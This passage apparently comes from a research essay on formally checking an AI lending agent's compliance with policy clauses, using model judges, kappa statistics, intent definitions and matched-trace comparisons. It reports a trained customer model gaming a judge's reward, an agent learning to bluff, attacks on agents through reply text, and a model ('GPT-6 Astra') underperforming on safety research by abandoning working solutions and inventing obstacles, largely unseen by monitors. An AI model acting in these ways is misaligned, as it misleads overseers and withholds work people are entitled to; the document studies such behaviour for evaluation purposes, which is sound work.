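If a payment plan has a $35 fee, a program could check whether the agent stated the fee by searching its messages for "35". The search would miss "thirty-five dollars" and "the same fee as last time", and it would wrongly accept "your balance is $35" and "we used to charge $35 for this".

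The order of events in C5 is no harder than in C1:

```
C5:  for all x in Customers:  (not agrees(x)) W states_fee(x)
```

Checking either atom requires understanding a sentence, but the lender can avoid this by changing how the agent works. If the agent has to use a tool that inserts the amount into a standard notice, `states_fee(x)` is true when the agent calls that tool. The program could also treat a call to `enrol_plan` as the agreement. This leaves a small gap, because if the customer writes "yes, sign me up" and the agent then sends the notice and enrols her, the formula returns "complied" although she agreed before she saw the fee. A button under the notice would close the gap, because she could not press it before the notice appeared.

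If the lender prefers to leave the wording free, it needs a judged atom, and model judges can be good at this kind of question. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) tested medical agents on dialogues with interruptions. Two people read 60 dialogues to decide whether the agent had asked a particular question about redness of the eye, and they agreed on all 60. A model judge matched them on 59. They then read a second set of 60 to decide whether the agent had covered the required content. They agreed on 55, and the judge matched their final verdict on 58. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to read one requirement on when to escalate a patient's case. The samples are small and the questions are narrow, but whether the agent stated the fee is also a narrow question.

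### Figures that no tool returned

A lender might also want to forbid the agent to state any figure that did not come from its records. Elkoussy and Perez encoded a similar rule for agents that answer questions about where to find things in a body of code. Their check extracts every identifier, file path and number from the final answer and requires each to appear in some tool's output:

```
for all e in Entities(answer):  e in Entities(tool outputs)
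```

This check is easy to compute, but it checks the agent's words, not what it claims with them. If the tools returned a balance of $4,310 and a fee of $35, an agent could tell the customer her fee is $4,310 and still pass.

The researchers compared the check with a model judge, which read the trace and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of the traces. That sounds fairly good, but Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09. Its formula is

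```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. The check passed 20.9 percent of answers and the judge passed 6.4 percent. At those rates, two random raters would both pass 1.3 percent of answers (0.209 × 0.064) and both fail 74.0 percent (0.791 × 0.936), so they would agree 75.4 percent of the time. The check and the judge agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 24.6, so kappa is 0.09.

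Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient, but the percentages don't really fit this. They imply that only about 2.5 percent of answers passed both tests, while another 4 percent or so failed the check but were accepted by the judge. That 4 percent is more than half of the answers the judge accepted. The check may sometimes be too strict, perhaps because it picks up strings that are not claims, or the judge may be too lenient. We can't determine which from agreement figures.

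Refusals also distort the results, because they pass this check trivially. When the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6 to 13.1 percent. Most of the increase came from refusals, and only 3.4 percent of its answers both passed and were correct. Similarly, a lender's agent that never mentions a figure would always pass, so the lender would need C5 alongside this rule.

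Kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is very rare. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05 percent of the time on one measure of medical conversations, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got the top score. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), neither human rater found any instance of one sales tactic, so chance agreement was 100 percent and kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero). Most of a lender's messages are presumably courteous, so anyone testing a check for C6 should report both percent agreement and kappa, and include plenty of rude messages in the test.

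### Promising, advising and consenting

J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising. The words alone may not show whether someone has done so. "I'll see that the fee comes off" is a promise even though it doesn't contain the word "promise", and "I can't promise anything" is not one. Similarly, "most people in your position take the twelve-month plan" is advice, though it isn't phrased as advice.

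Rules that require consent also depend on what the customer says. A customer who writes "okay" may be agreeing, or may only be showing that she has read the message. Her "yes" may also cover less than the agent assumes. In the airline test by Yu and colleagues, the measured violation rate fell by nearly half if one "yes" could count as consent to several changes.

Programs that detect these acts tend to rely on keywords. According to Kang and colleagues, the airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues published uses hand-made keyword lists that fail when someone paraphrases. A list containing "go ahead", for instance, would miss "sounds good, do it" and accept "before I say go ahead, what does it cost?"

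Kang and colleagues also divided the airline's policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 of them (67 percent) depend on the conversation or on the result of an earlier tool call, not only on the tool call being checked. A second paper, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), puts the share of such procedural requirements at 98 percent for the phone company and about 100 percent for the shop.

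These figures overstate the difficulty for a trace predicate, which can read earlier tool results. By the first paper's labels, ten of the airline's 29 requirements need only those results, and 19 of the 43 need the conversation. A program could also check some of those 19, including the hand-off message and the limit of one tool call per turn. However, the researchers count "Do not offer compensation for any other reason" as checkable from the tool call alone, and the tool call shows a voucher that the agent issues but not one that it only offers.

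If a requirement depends on the conversation, a check on the tool call alone can't enforce it. For example, an agent can make the same booking call after the user clearly confirms or without any confirmation. A check limited to the call gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Kang and colleagues tested this with a model that reviewed each proposed change before it took effect. They used 26 tasks that required a change and ran each task four times. When they removed the dialogue from the reviewer's input, none of the 104 runs succeeded. With the dialogue restored, 26 percent succeeded, and adding a checklist for each tool raised this to 44 percent.

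### How τ²-bench scores speech

Kang and colleagues paraphrase one of the airline's clauses as "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks". An agent can break this rule with a single sentence, and whether τ²-bench detects the violation depends on which tests the task includes.

The benchmark from Barres and colleagues can compare the final database with the expected one, look for required tool calls, or check whether the agent communicated certain information. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes this last check as rule-based, so it is the same kind of check as the searches for "35". A task can also include a statement in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". A person or model has to read the conversation to decide whether such a statement is true. In the UK government's version of the benchmark, described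 in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a grading model does this for the airline tasks. In a banking domain from a later revision, the score depends on the final database and on whether the agent took the required actions, and nothing tests what the agent says.

Suppose the agent offers a voucher that nobody asked for. If the customer accepts and the agent issues it, the database is wrong and the task fails. If she declines, the database is unchanged and the agent can still get full marks. This scoring is reasonable for a benchmark that mainly tests task completion, but a high score is weak evidence that an agent follows its policy's rules about what it says.

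### Consent records and harmful replies

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) formalise only the part of the τ²-bench policies that they can enforce at a tool call, which leaves out most clauses about what the agent says. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that their guard program decides exactly as the rules' formal meaning requires. Agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without the guard, and none with it.

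Some of the rules require the customer's confirmation before a change. The guard checks for a consent record, which covers one exact action with the details the customer saw. The agent can use each record only once, so one yes cannot cover three changes. The proofs do not cover how a free conversation is turned into a consent record. The design assumes a trusted confirmation screen, but in the experiments a language model read the dialogue and decided whether the customer had confirmed. The researchers later found that it had got some records wrong. The proof therefore guarantees that no change happens without a record, but not that the customer agreed. A real screen with a button would remove most of this weakness, but the customer would have to leave the conversation to press it.

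A guard on tool calls also does little about harm in the reply itself. For example, a lender's agent could obey every rule about tools and still tell a customer that bailiffs are on their way. On a second benchmark, where attackers try to make agents misbehave, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. The lower figure overstates the guard's value, because it blocked nearly all changes in this test, including legitimate ones. When the harm was in the reply text, attacks on the customer-service and travel agents succeeded in 30.2 percent of episodes with the guard and 41.0 percent without it. Some attacks on medical agents, such as getting one to ignore a patient's allergies, could also succeed through the reply alone.

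### Four clauses that went to a judge

Mishra and colleagues trained a small model to pose as a customer and provoke their flight-booking agent into breaking its policies. They had programs to detect violations of 16 of the 20 policies. They left the other four to a model judge during training, and all four concern speech:

- Mention premium options when they are available.
- Suggest a return trip when it seems appropriate.
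- Obtain explicit confirmation before changing anything.
- Never reveal internal pricing.

Two of the researchers then labelled 208 instances by hand and disagreed on only one, so the clauses were clear, at least to people who had worked on them. The judge matched their verdicts on 39.6 percent of the 207 instances they agreed on, with a kappa of 0.084.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
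|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge found nearly all the real violations, but it flagged 77 percent of the instances, while people flagged 20 percent. It had seemed reliable because repeated runs gave the same label more than 90 percent of the time, but this agreement showed only that it made the same mistakes consistently.

None of the judge's flags on the confirmation clause was correct. The clause applies only when the agent is about to change something, which rarely happened, and a program can easily detect the tool call that would make the change. Consulting the judge only when there was such a call would presumably have prevented most of these false alarms.

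The errors also affected training, because the judge's verdicts were part of the reward. With one training method, flags on the confirmation clause rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a program that looked for changes made without confirmation could verify none of them. The small model seems to have learned to trigger the judge's mistakes.

The researchers later replaced the judge with programs for all four clauses, using text patterns and recorded tool results. Their main measure is the share of the 20 policies that the agent broke at least once. For the best trained models, this share fell from 60 to 55 percent because the confirmation clause no longer counted as broken. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

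The judge's errors mattered, though less for the headline measure than for the count of violations. The headline measure counts a policy as broken if even one violation turns up in 50 conversations, so false alarms affect it only when a policy has no real violations. The count of violations is much more sensitive, and before the re-scoring, three of the four judged clauses supplied 77 percent of all the violations recorded for the best models. Mishra and colleagues accept that the replacement programs may instead miss violations that depend on meaning.

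The judge in the medical study was right about 97 percent of the time on questions that seem no easier. A lender therefore can't assume that a judge will work for C5 just because one worked for eye redness, and has to compare its own judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on its own clauses.

### Courtesy and pressure

People mostly agree about the clauses above, and the problem is getting a machine to match their judgments. Tone has the further problem that people disagree with each other about it.

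Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three communication experts to rate 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another responds. The experts answered 21 questions, each about some of the conversations. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Untrained crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less.

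The medians hide large differences between questions. These are four of them:

| Did the responder... | Between pairs of experts | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| ask questions and encourage elaboration? | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| give unsolicited advice? | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 |
| dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

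Experts agreed more when they could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, than when they had to judge what the speaker intended or how the listener felt. The question about dismissing emotions is probably the closest to C6, and the model did worst on it. A different model did better in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), scoring 0.35 on that question. It averaged 0.58 over the six questions in that group, matching the best pair of experts.

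One responder wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each labeled it differently, and one said it validated the other person's emotions.

On six questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had received the replies. The crowdworkers agreed with those people more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11), so the crowdworkers were not necessarily wrong. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar. Even so, a lender that builds a courtesy check from its supervisors' verdicts may get one that matches the supervisors' judgment and not the customers', and C6 doesn't specify which group should decide.

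There is less evidence about pressure. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), a model labelled the moves in disputes between a buyer and a seller with 81 percent accuracy. The instructions for human labellers include the example "Otherwise, I will fire you", which is an explicit threat. A lender's agent is more likely to write "this could affect your credit record", which may be a fair warning or a threat. Pressure can also build over several messages. One polite payment reminder is fine, but six in ten minutes are not, and a check that reads one message at a time will pass all six.

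The lender could look at customers' reactions instead. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) had a model rate the sentiment of customers in Alibaba's service chats on a five-point scale, and the model's ratings matched people's 87 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Agreement was much better than for empathy, but customers' sentiment is a poor proxy for the agent's courtesy. A customer can be furious about a fee that the agent explained politely, or grateful to an agent that has just pressed her into a plan she can't afford.

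A judge's average accuracy can also be misleading, because judges do best on the cases where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. When all five agreed, which happened about a quarter of the time, a model judge's yes-or-no verdict was right 93 percent of the time. When the winning label had only two votes, the verdict was right 76 percent of the time. The lender can get reliable verdicts on clear cases such as insults, though it might not need a judge to catch them.

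### Small errors over twenty turns

Suppose the lender finds an excellent tone check that is wrong on only 1 percent of acceptable messages. C6 applies to every message the agent sends:

```
C6:  G (agent_message → acceptable_tone)
```

A check that accepts 99 percent of acceptable messages has about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of accepting all 20 agent messages in a faultless conversation. The formula therefore reports a violation in about 18 percent of such conversations. Lowering that rate to 1 percent would require a check that is wrong on only about one message in 2,000.

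This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If they cluster in a few conversations, the check flags fewer conversations, down to 1 percent in the extreme case. If they are spread evenly, perhaps because the judge wrongly flags a stock phrase that the agent never uses twice with the same customer, the share rises to at most 20 percent.

At this rate, false alarms would far outnumber real violations. If 200 of 10,000 conversations each contained one rude message, and the check caught 90 percent of rude messages, it would flag about 183 of those 200 conversations and about 1,780 of the other 9,800. Only 9 percent of the flagged conversations would contain a rude message. Requiring two flagged messages per conversation would cut false alarms from 18 percent to 1.7 percent of the conversations without a rude message. But the check would then catch only 16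 percent of the conversations with one, because most of them have no second message that it would flag.

When a clause requires something to happen at least once, the detector is more likely to wrongly pass an agent that sends more messages. If a detector mistakes 1 percent of ordinary messages for a statement of the fee, it will wrongly pass 18 percent of the agents that never mention the fee and send 20 messages before the customer agrees.

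The lender could instead ask the judge for one verdict on the whole conversation. Errors would then not add up over the turns, and the judge would see all six reminders together, though it might miss a single rude remark in a long transcript.

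## Rules that depend on intent, purpose or equal treatment

C7 forbids the agent from waiving a fee just to end the conversation. A program can easily detect a waiver, because the agent has to call a tool to make one. But the lender wants the agent to waive fees for customers in hardship, and the tool call looks the same whatever the agent's reason.

### The agent's reasons and the customer's

Some clauses depend on the customer's intent instead. "If the customer intends fraud, freeze the account" is hard to check for much the same reason as C4, because the customer's intent is outside the trace. The lender can look for evidence, such as a forged payslip, and it may learn the truth months later when the customer disappears with the money. It could also base the clause on what the agent can see, such as documents that don't match.

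C7 and "do not mislead the customer" depend on the agent's own reasons. No later event will reveal why the agent waived a fee. But the lender can rerun its agent on an altered conversation, which it can't do with a customer.

Many clauses in privacy law depend on purpose or belief. Under HIPAA, the US law on health records, a hospital may disclose a patient's records for treatment, and may alert the police to a death if it suspects a crime. Without the condition about suspicion, the hospital could give the police the records of anyone who had died. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues call purposes and beliefs "subjective", meaning that they have no mechanical representation. Their checking program treats each basic condition in the law as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the law as the log allows and outputs the rest. Conditions about purpose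 or belief stay unknown until a human auditor decides them.

### Two identical traces

Suppose a customer writes that she lost her job in March, that she has now explained this three times, and that she isn't leaving until someone removes her $35 late fee. The agent calls `waive_fee` and tells her that the fee is gone, and she ends the chat. One agent might do this because she lost her job, and another because it was the quickest way to end the chat. Both could send exactly the same messages, which leads to a short argument:

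1. A trace predicate returns the same verdict for identical traces.
2. A fee waived for hardship and a fee waived merely to end the conversation can leave identical traces.
3. C7 permits the waiver for hardship and forbids the other one.
4. So every trace predicate gives the wrong verdict on at least one of them.

The first premise follows from the definition of a function, and the third is the clause itself. The second needs a qualification. If a model has frozen settings and no randomness, the same input always produces the same internal computation. If the trace also records everything the model receives, identical traces from that model would have the same reasons behind them, so a predicate matching C7 would exist for that model. But nobody could write it without finding out why the model acted in each case, and it could be wrong as soon as the lender switched models. Many agents also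 run with some randomness, so even a single model might reach the same waiver in different ways.

A program can still catch some bad waivers. The lender could require a recorded ground for every waiver, such as a job loss in the customer's file, and block any waiver without one. Like the floor for C3, this check would find clear violations and leave the rest undecided. The waiver for the customer who lost her job would pass, whatever the agent's reason for granting it.

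### Logging the agent's reasoning

One could reply that the trace should contain more. In Elkoussy and Perez's model of an agent, the language model produces a thought at each step before it calls a tool, but the recorded tuple omits the thought. If the lender logged it, one trace might contain "she lost her job, so she qualifies" and the other "she'll argue for another hour, so I'll just remove it". A reviewer could then tell the otherwise identical traces apart.

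This works only if the written reasoning reflects what led to the waiver. Researchers have often tested this by adding a hint to a question, finding the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Models often leave it out. Written reasoning tends to reveal more when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the important steps. Deciding whether to waive a $35 fee is not that hard, so C7 is a poor candidate for this method.

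The log is still useful because it may contain an admission. If the agent writes that it is removing the fee to stop an argument, the lender can be fairly confident that it broke C7. An acceptable reason is much weaker evidence, since an agent could write "the customer qualifies for hardship relief" whether or not it broke the rule. As with C4, training the agent on a check that reads its reasoning may remove the admissions without removing the behaviour. The argument about identical traces therefore still applies when the record includes the agent's reasoning, though to fewer cases.

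### Purpose as planning

Another reply is that intent and purpose have formal definitions, so a program should be able to compute them. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) says an action is for a purpose if someone chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't observe the planning, but can work out what a rational person with only that purpose would have done and compare this with the log.

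Their example is a physician who takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice he owns. He is allowed to send it only for treatment, but he also profits from the referral. In their model, he can make a diagnosis from 90 percent of X-rays without help. For the other 10 percent, he needs the practice's special technique, which produces a diagnosis 80 percent of the time.

If the X-ray was clear and he sent it anyway, he delayed the diagnosis for nothing. No optimal plan for treatment includes that step, so the auditor can conclude that he broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was best for the patient but also profitable, and the auditor can't tell from the log which reason he had. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that permits only one purpose.

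They add that even the physician's whole strategy could be the same for either purpose. This seems wrong for the numbers in their example, because a physician who cared only about profit would also send the clear X-rays. An auditor could therefore learn more from reviewing many of his cases than from a single log.

C7 prohibits a purpose instead of requiring one, which reverses what the auditor can prove. The agent complied if waiving the fee could not have been part of any sensible plan to end the conversation, perhaps because the customer had already said goodbye. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors investigate only the inconclusive cases that no permitted purpose explains. For C7, these would be waivers that helped to end a conversation with a customer who showed no sign of hardship.

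The method assumes that the person or agent plans well, but a careless agent might waive a fee after the customer has gone, and a clumsy attempt to help a patient could look like profiteering. The audit also cannot distinguish the two identical traces, because with a fixed model of the environment its result depends only on the log.

An agent's reasons for waiving a fee help predict what it will do in other conversations. An agent that waives fees to end arguments will probably also waive them for aggressive customers who can easily pay, and refuse to waive them for quiet customers who can't. If an agent always did what a well-motivated agent would do, its reasons would make no difference to customers, and the lender might not mind what they were.

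### A definition of intent

Definitions of intent usually start from the idea that people won't bother to do something if the result they want will happen anyway. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

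Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a formula. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a, which is the average value of its results to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Let REF be a set of alternative actions. The agent intends to affect the outcomes O by doing a if there is a set of outcomes O′, containing O, such that

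```
(a)  EU(a) ≤ the best EU(a′) for any a′ in REF,
             with O′ fixed as a would leave it

(b)  for every smaller set O* within O′:
     EU(a) > the best EU(a′) for any a′ in REF,
             with O* fixed as a would leave it
```

Condition (a) means that if the outcomes in O′ would occur whatever the agent did, some alternative to a would be at least as good as a. Condition (b) excludes side effects by allowing only necessary outcomes in O′.

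To apply this to C7, suppose that the only alternative to waiving the fee is refusing, which neither relieves the customer's hardship nor ends the chat, and has a utility of 0. Waiving does both but costs 4 units. Three agents value the two results differently:

| Agent | Value of relief | Value of ending the chat | EU(waive) | Outcomes intended | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | Relief | Complied |
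| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | Ending the chat | Violated |
| C | 10 | 10 | 16 | Both | Complied |

All three agents waive the fee, because waiving is worth 6 to agents A and B and 16 to agent C, while refusing is worth 0. If relief were guaranteed, A would get 10 by refusing and only 6 by waiving, so relief was its reason. If only the end of the chat were guaranteed, A would still get 0 by refusing, so it would waive the fee. The results are reversed for B, so its reason was to end the chat. C would still waive the fee if either result were guaranteed, because refusing would be worth only 10. If both were guaranteed, refusing would be worth 20 and C would refuse. C therefore intends both results, and on the natural reading of "merely" it complies with C7.

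The definition gives a clear and sensible answer in each case, but it uses the columns of values, which are not in the trace. It also needs a causal model that describes how each action would affect each outcome. In the table, these were simple assumptions. Someone who applied the definition to a real agent, such as a language model, would have to discover what the agent values and what it expects each action to cause, because neither is listed anywhere.

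What someone intended also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intended only to impress her. The lender would likewise have to decide whether to compare granting a waiver with refusing it, offering a payment plan or transferring the customer to a person.

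### Rerunning the conversation

Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour alone. Someone fixes an outcome in advance, so that the agent's actions can't affect it, and runs the agent again. If the agent behaves differently, the outcome was one of its reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with their definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent always chooses the best action under any change to its environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

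The researchers tried the method on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. They also told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave no hints if the user had already said the word, but still gave them if the user had said "apple".

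The lender could test C7 in the same way. It could replay the chat with the customer who lost her job, but have her add that she has to catch a train in two minutes whatever the agent decides. The chat will then end soon either way, so if the agent no longer waives the fee, it probably waived it the first time to end the chat.

However, a new sentence can change more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, it had not recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a customer who is about to catch a train might seem less desperate, and the agent might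 refuse for that reason.

Someone also has to decide whether two replies are meaningfully different. This is easy for C7, because the agent either calls `waive_fee` or doesn't. A bigger problem is that the agent's replies can vary randomly between runs, so the lender would need to run each version many times. Suppose the agent waives the fee in 80 of 100 runs of the original chat and 30 of 100 runs of the altered one. If guaranteeing the end of the chat never makes the agent waive a fee it would otherwise have refused, then ending the chat made the difference in about 50 of the 80 waivers. But the test can't identify which 50, so the lender learns more about the agent in general than about any one waiver.

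This is a valid formal check that can distinguish agents whose original traces were identical, but it is not a trace predicate because its result depends on runs that are not in the trace.

### "Do not mislead"

A clause against misleading the customer can't be written as a formal check on a trace either, because it depends on what the customer believes as well as what the agent intends. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines an agent as deceiving someone about a statement if the agent intentionally causes that person's decision, the person falsely believes the statement, and the agent does not believe it.

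Suppose the lender's agent tells the customer that a fee will rise next month, and she pays today. If the fee schedule in the trace shows no increase, a program can verify that the statement was false. But the agent might have misread the schedule, or the customer might have planned to pay today anyway. The definition also makes beliefs depend on counterfactuals. If the customer acts as though she had seen that the fee will rise, and would have acted differently had she seen that it won't, then she believes that it will rise.

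Sahbane and colleagues built a program that checks all three conditions and tested it on two small games. In one, a player is strong nine times out of ten and, when weak, can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. Without the check, the trained player learned to bluff. When the researchers used the check during training to reject deceptive strategies, the players learned the best honest strategy in both games. The program needs a complete causal model of the game and an honest strategy for comparison, and it goes through every possible situation. The bluffing game has only two, and the researchers warn that this approach might become impractical in larger games.

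### Seven calls in seven days

Courts must decide intent without a causal model, and they usually infer it from conduct. The U.S. Code (2023) forbids debt collectors from calling someone repeatedly or continuously "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". In *Fox v. ProCollect Inc* (2019), the court considered evidence such as the volume and frequency of the calls.

The number of calls alone doesn't show whether a collector intended to harass. The law firm Severson describes a 2012 decision in which a judge found no harassment in about 77 call attempts over eight months. In another case, a collector allegedly made 77 calls in 73 days to someone who had twice asked it to stop, and the judge held that a reasonable juror could find an intent to harass.

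Regulation F, which implements the statute, sets two numerical limits on a collector's calls to a particular person about a particular debt. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, the collector may not call more than seven times within seven consecutive days, and may not call within seven days of a phone conversation with that person about the debt, counting the day of the conversation. Calls made with the person's prior consent can fall outside these limits. The regulation presumes that a collector who exceeds either limit has broken the rule against harassing calls, and that a collector who stays within both has complied.

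A program can easily check both limits, but the presumptions are rebuttable, which means that evidence can overturn them. The CFPB gives examples in its commentary:

| Calls | Presumption | Evidence that may overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| One on Wednesday and six more on Friday | Complied | The six calls came on a single day |
| Eight in seven days | Violated | The law required the eighth call, which told the borrower about ways to avoid foreclosure |
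| An immediate call back after a settlement discussion | Violated | The line had dropped |

The regulation uses the number of calls as a proxy for intent, but lets someone argue that the number is misleading in a particular case. A trace predicate that reported a violation after every eighth call would not allow that argument, and would turn a presumption into a fixed rule.

The commentary also makes intent easier to prove. When deciding whether evidence overturns a presumption, it assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions. A collector who calls twice in five minutes can't defend itself just by saying it meant no harm. The test therefore depends mostly on effects rather than motive, and an outsider can judge those effects from the calls and what the person had said earlier.

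A separate clause in the regulation forbids any conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, whatever the collector intended. The commentary's example is a collector that makes seven unanswered calls in a week, which is within the limit, and also sends a series of unsolicited emails. The combined effect is probably harassment. Without a clause like this, an agent trained to stay under the call limit might switch to email.

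The lender could write a similar presumption for C7. For example, it could presume a violation when the agent waives a fee for a customer with no recorded hardship after more than 20 minutes of argument, and let a reviewer overturn it. This would take little effort and would probably be useful. But conduct is weaker evidence for C7 than for harassment. Repeated calls are most of what makes the conduct harassing, and they appear in the record of one customer's account. A single waiver shows no such pattern, and its natural consequences include both relieving the customer and ending the chat.

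A pattern might appear across many customers. Suppose that among similar customers with no recorded hardship, the agent waives the fee for 2 percent of those in short chats and 35 percent of those in long ones. The lender would have good reason to suspect that the agent waives fees to end long chats, but it couldn't be sure that this was the reason for any particular waiver.

### Customers in like circumstances

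C8 requires the agent to treat customers in similar circumstances alike, so it can only be checked by comparing traces. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. A trace predicate corresponds to a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets.

C8 can't be a trace predicate. Let s be a trace in which the agent waives the fee for customer 17, and t one in which it refuses to waive it for customer 18, whose circumstances are the same. An agent that always waives the fee in these circumstances could produce s without breaking C8, so any predicate for C8 has to pass s. An agent that always refuses could likewise produce t, so the predicate has to pass t. The predicate therefore passes both traces even when a single agent produces them, which C8 forbids.

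The logics for hyperproperties solve this by adding quantifiers over whole traces:

```
C8:  for all traces s, t in Log:
       like_circumstances(s, t) → same_treatment(s, t)
```

Two traces are enough to prove a violation, and a program could compare all the pairs in a log. A log of 10,000 conversations has about 50 million pairs, but the program can save time by grouping the customers first. Defining `like_circumstances` is harder. The customer's income and missed payments presumably matter, and her surname presumably doesn't, but whether her having asked three times should matter is less clear. "Like" is a standard, so C8 needs either a judged atom or a list of relevant facts that someone chose in advance.

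The formula is also too strict for an agent with any randomness. If an agent waives the fee for 80 percent of customers in a group, two customers from that group will get different treatment 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the agent ignores who they are. A more practical version of C8 would require customers in similar circumstances to have the same chance of a waiver.

### Personality and refunds

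Borkakoty and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their test on Amazon's returns policy by having the same ten simulated customers make each request. They designed the requests so that the same outcomes were defensible whatever the customer's personality. A judge model scored how well each conversation and its result served the customer's goals and how well they served the company's interests, and the researchers subtracted the company score from the customer score.

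Customers who were more extraverted (rank correlation 0.077) or more neurotic (0.109) got results that favoured them slightly more, while more agreeable customers (−0.054) got results that favoured the company slightly more. The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in ranks. Openness and conscientiousness had no significant correlation with the results.

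Borkakoty and colleagues say that this raises questions about fairness, since the agents appeared to reward customers for being less agreeable. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the reported p-values. The result for agreeableness (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five traits. More importantly, there were only ten customers, who also differed in age, income and communication style. If the two most neurotic customers also happened to be the most direct, the researchers could hardly separate the effects of the two traits. To isolate personality, they would need many more customers, or pairs that differed in only one trait.

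The agent's own instructions had a clearer effect. For all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused returns most often and those with a "very helpful" persona least often. A lender that gave different personas to different agents could therefore break C8 without any agent considering who the customer was.

### Matched tasks

Comparisons can also reveal differences that developers didn't intend and that are hard to see in individual traces. Suppose a company gives a model matched pairs of coding tasks and varies only how it describes the work. The model completes 10 percent of the tasks described as safety research and 16 percent of those described as research on making models more capable.

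Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so some traces looked suspicious even without a comparison. But the model left most items unfinished under both descriptions, so a single unfinished item was weak evidence of anything. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Comparing results under the two descriptions revealed the drop but did not explain it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

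The lender could test C7 and C8 with the same design, by sending its agent pairs of simulated customers who differ only in how much they argue, or only in their names. It would need about 490 independent conversations of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between waiver rates of 10 and 16 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It could run these in an afternoon with simulated customers, but a small lender might wait months for enough real customers.

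## Putting a human or model judgment inside a formal check

Even when a program can't check a whole clause, it can usually check part of it. Deciding whether a customer seems vulnerable takes judgment, but a program can tell whether the agent stopped asking for money and referred the customer to a specialist. The lender can therefore formalise the structure of C4 and leave the question of vulnerability as a judged atom, which a person or a language model decides.

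### C4 with one judged atom

The formula is the one that used account flags, with `seems_vulnerable(x)` in place of `flag_seen(x)`:

```
C4, judged:  for all x in Customers:
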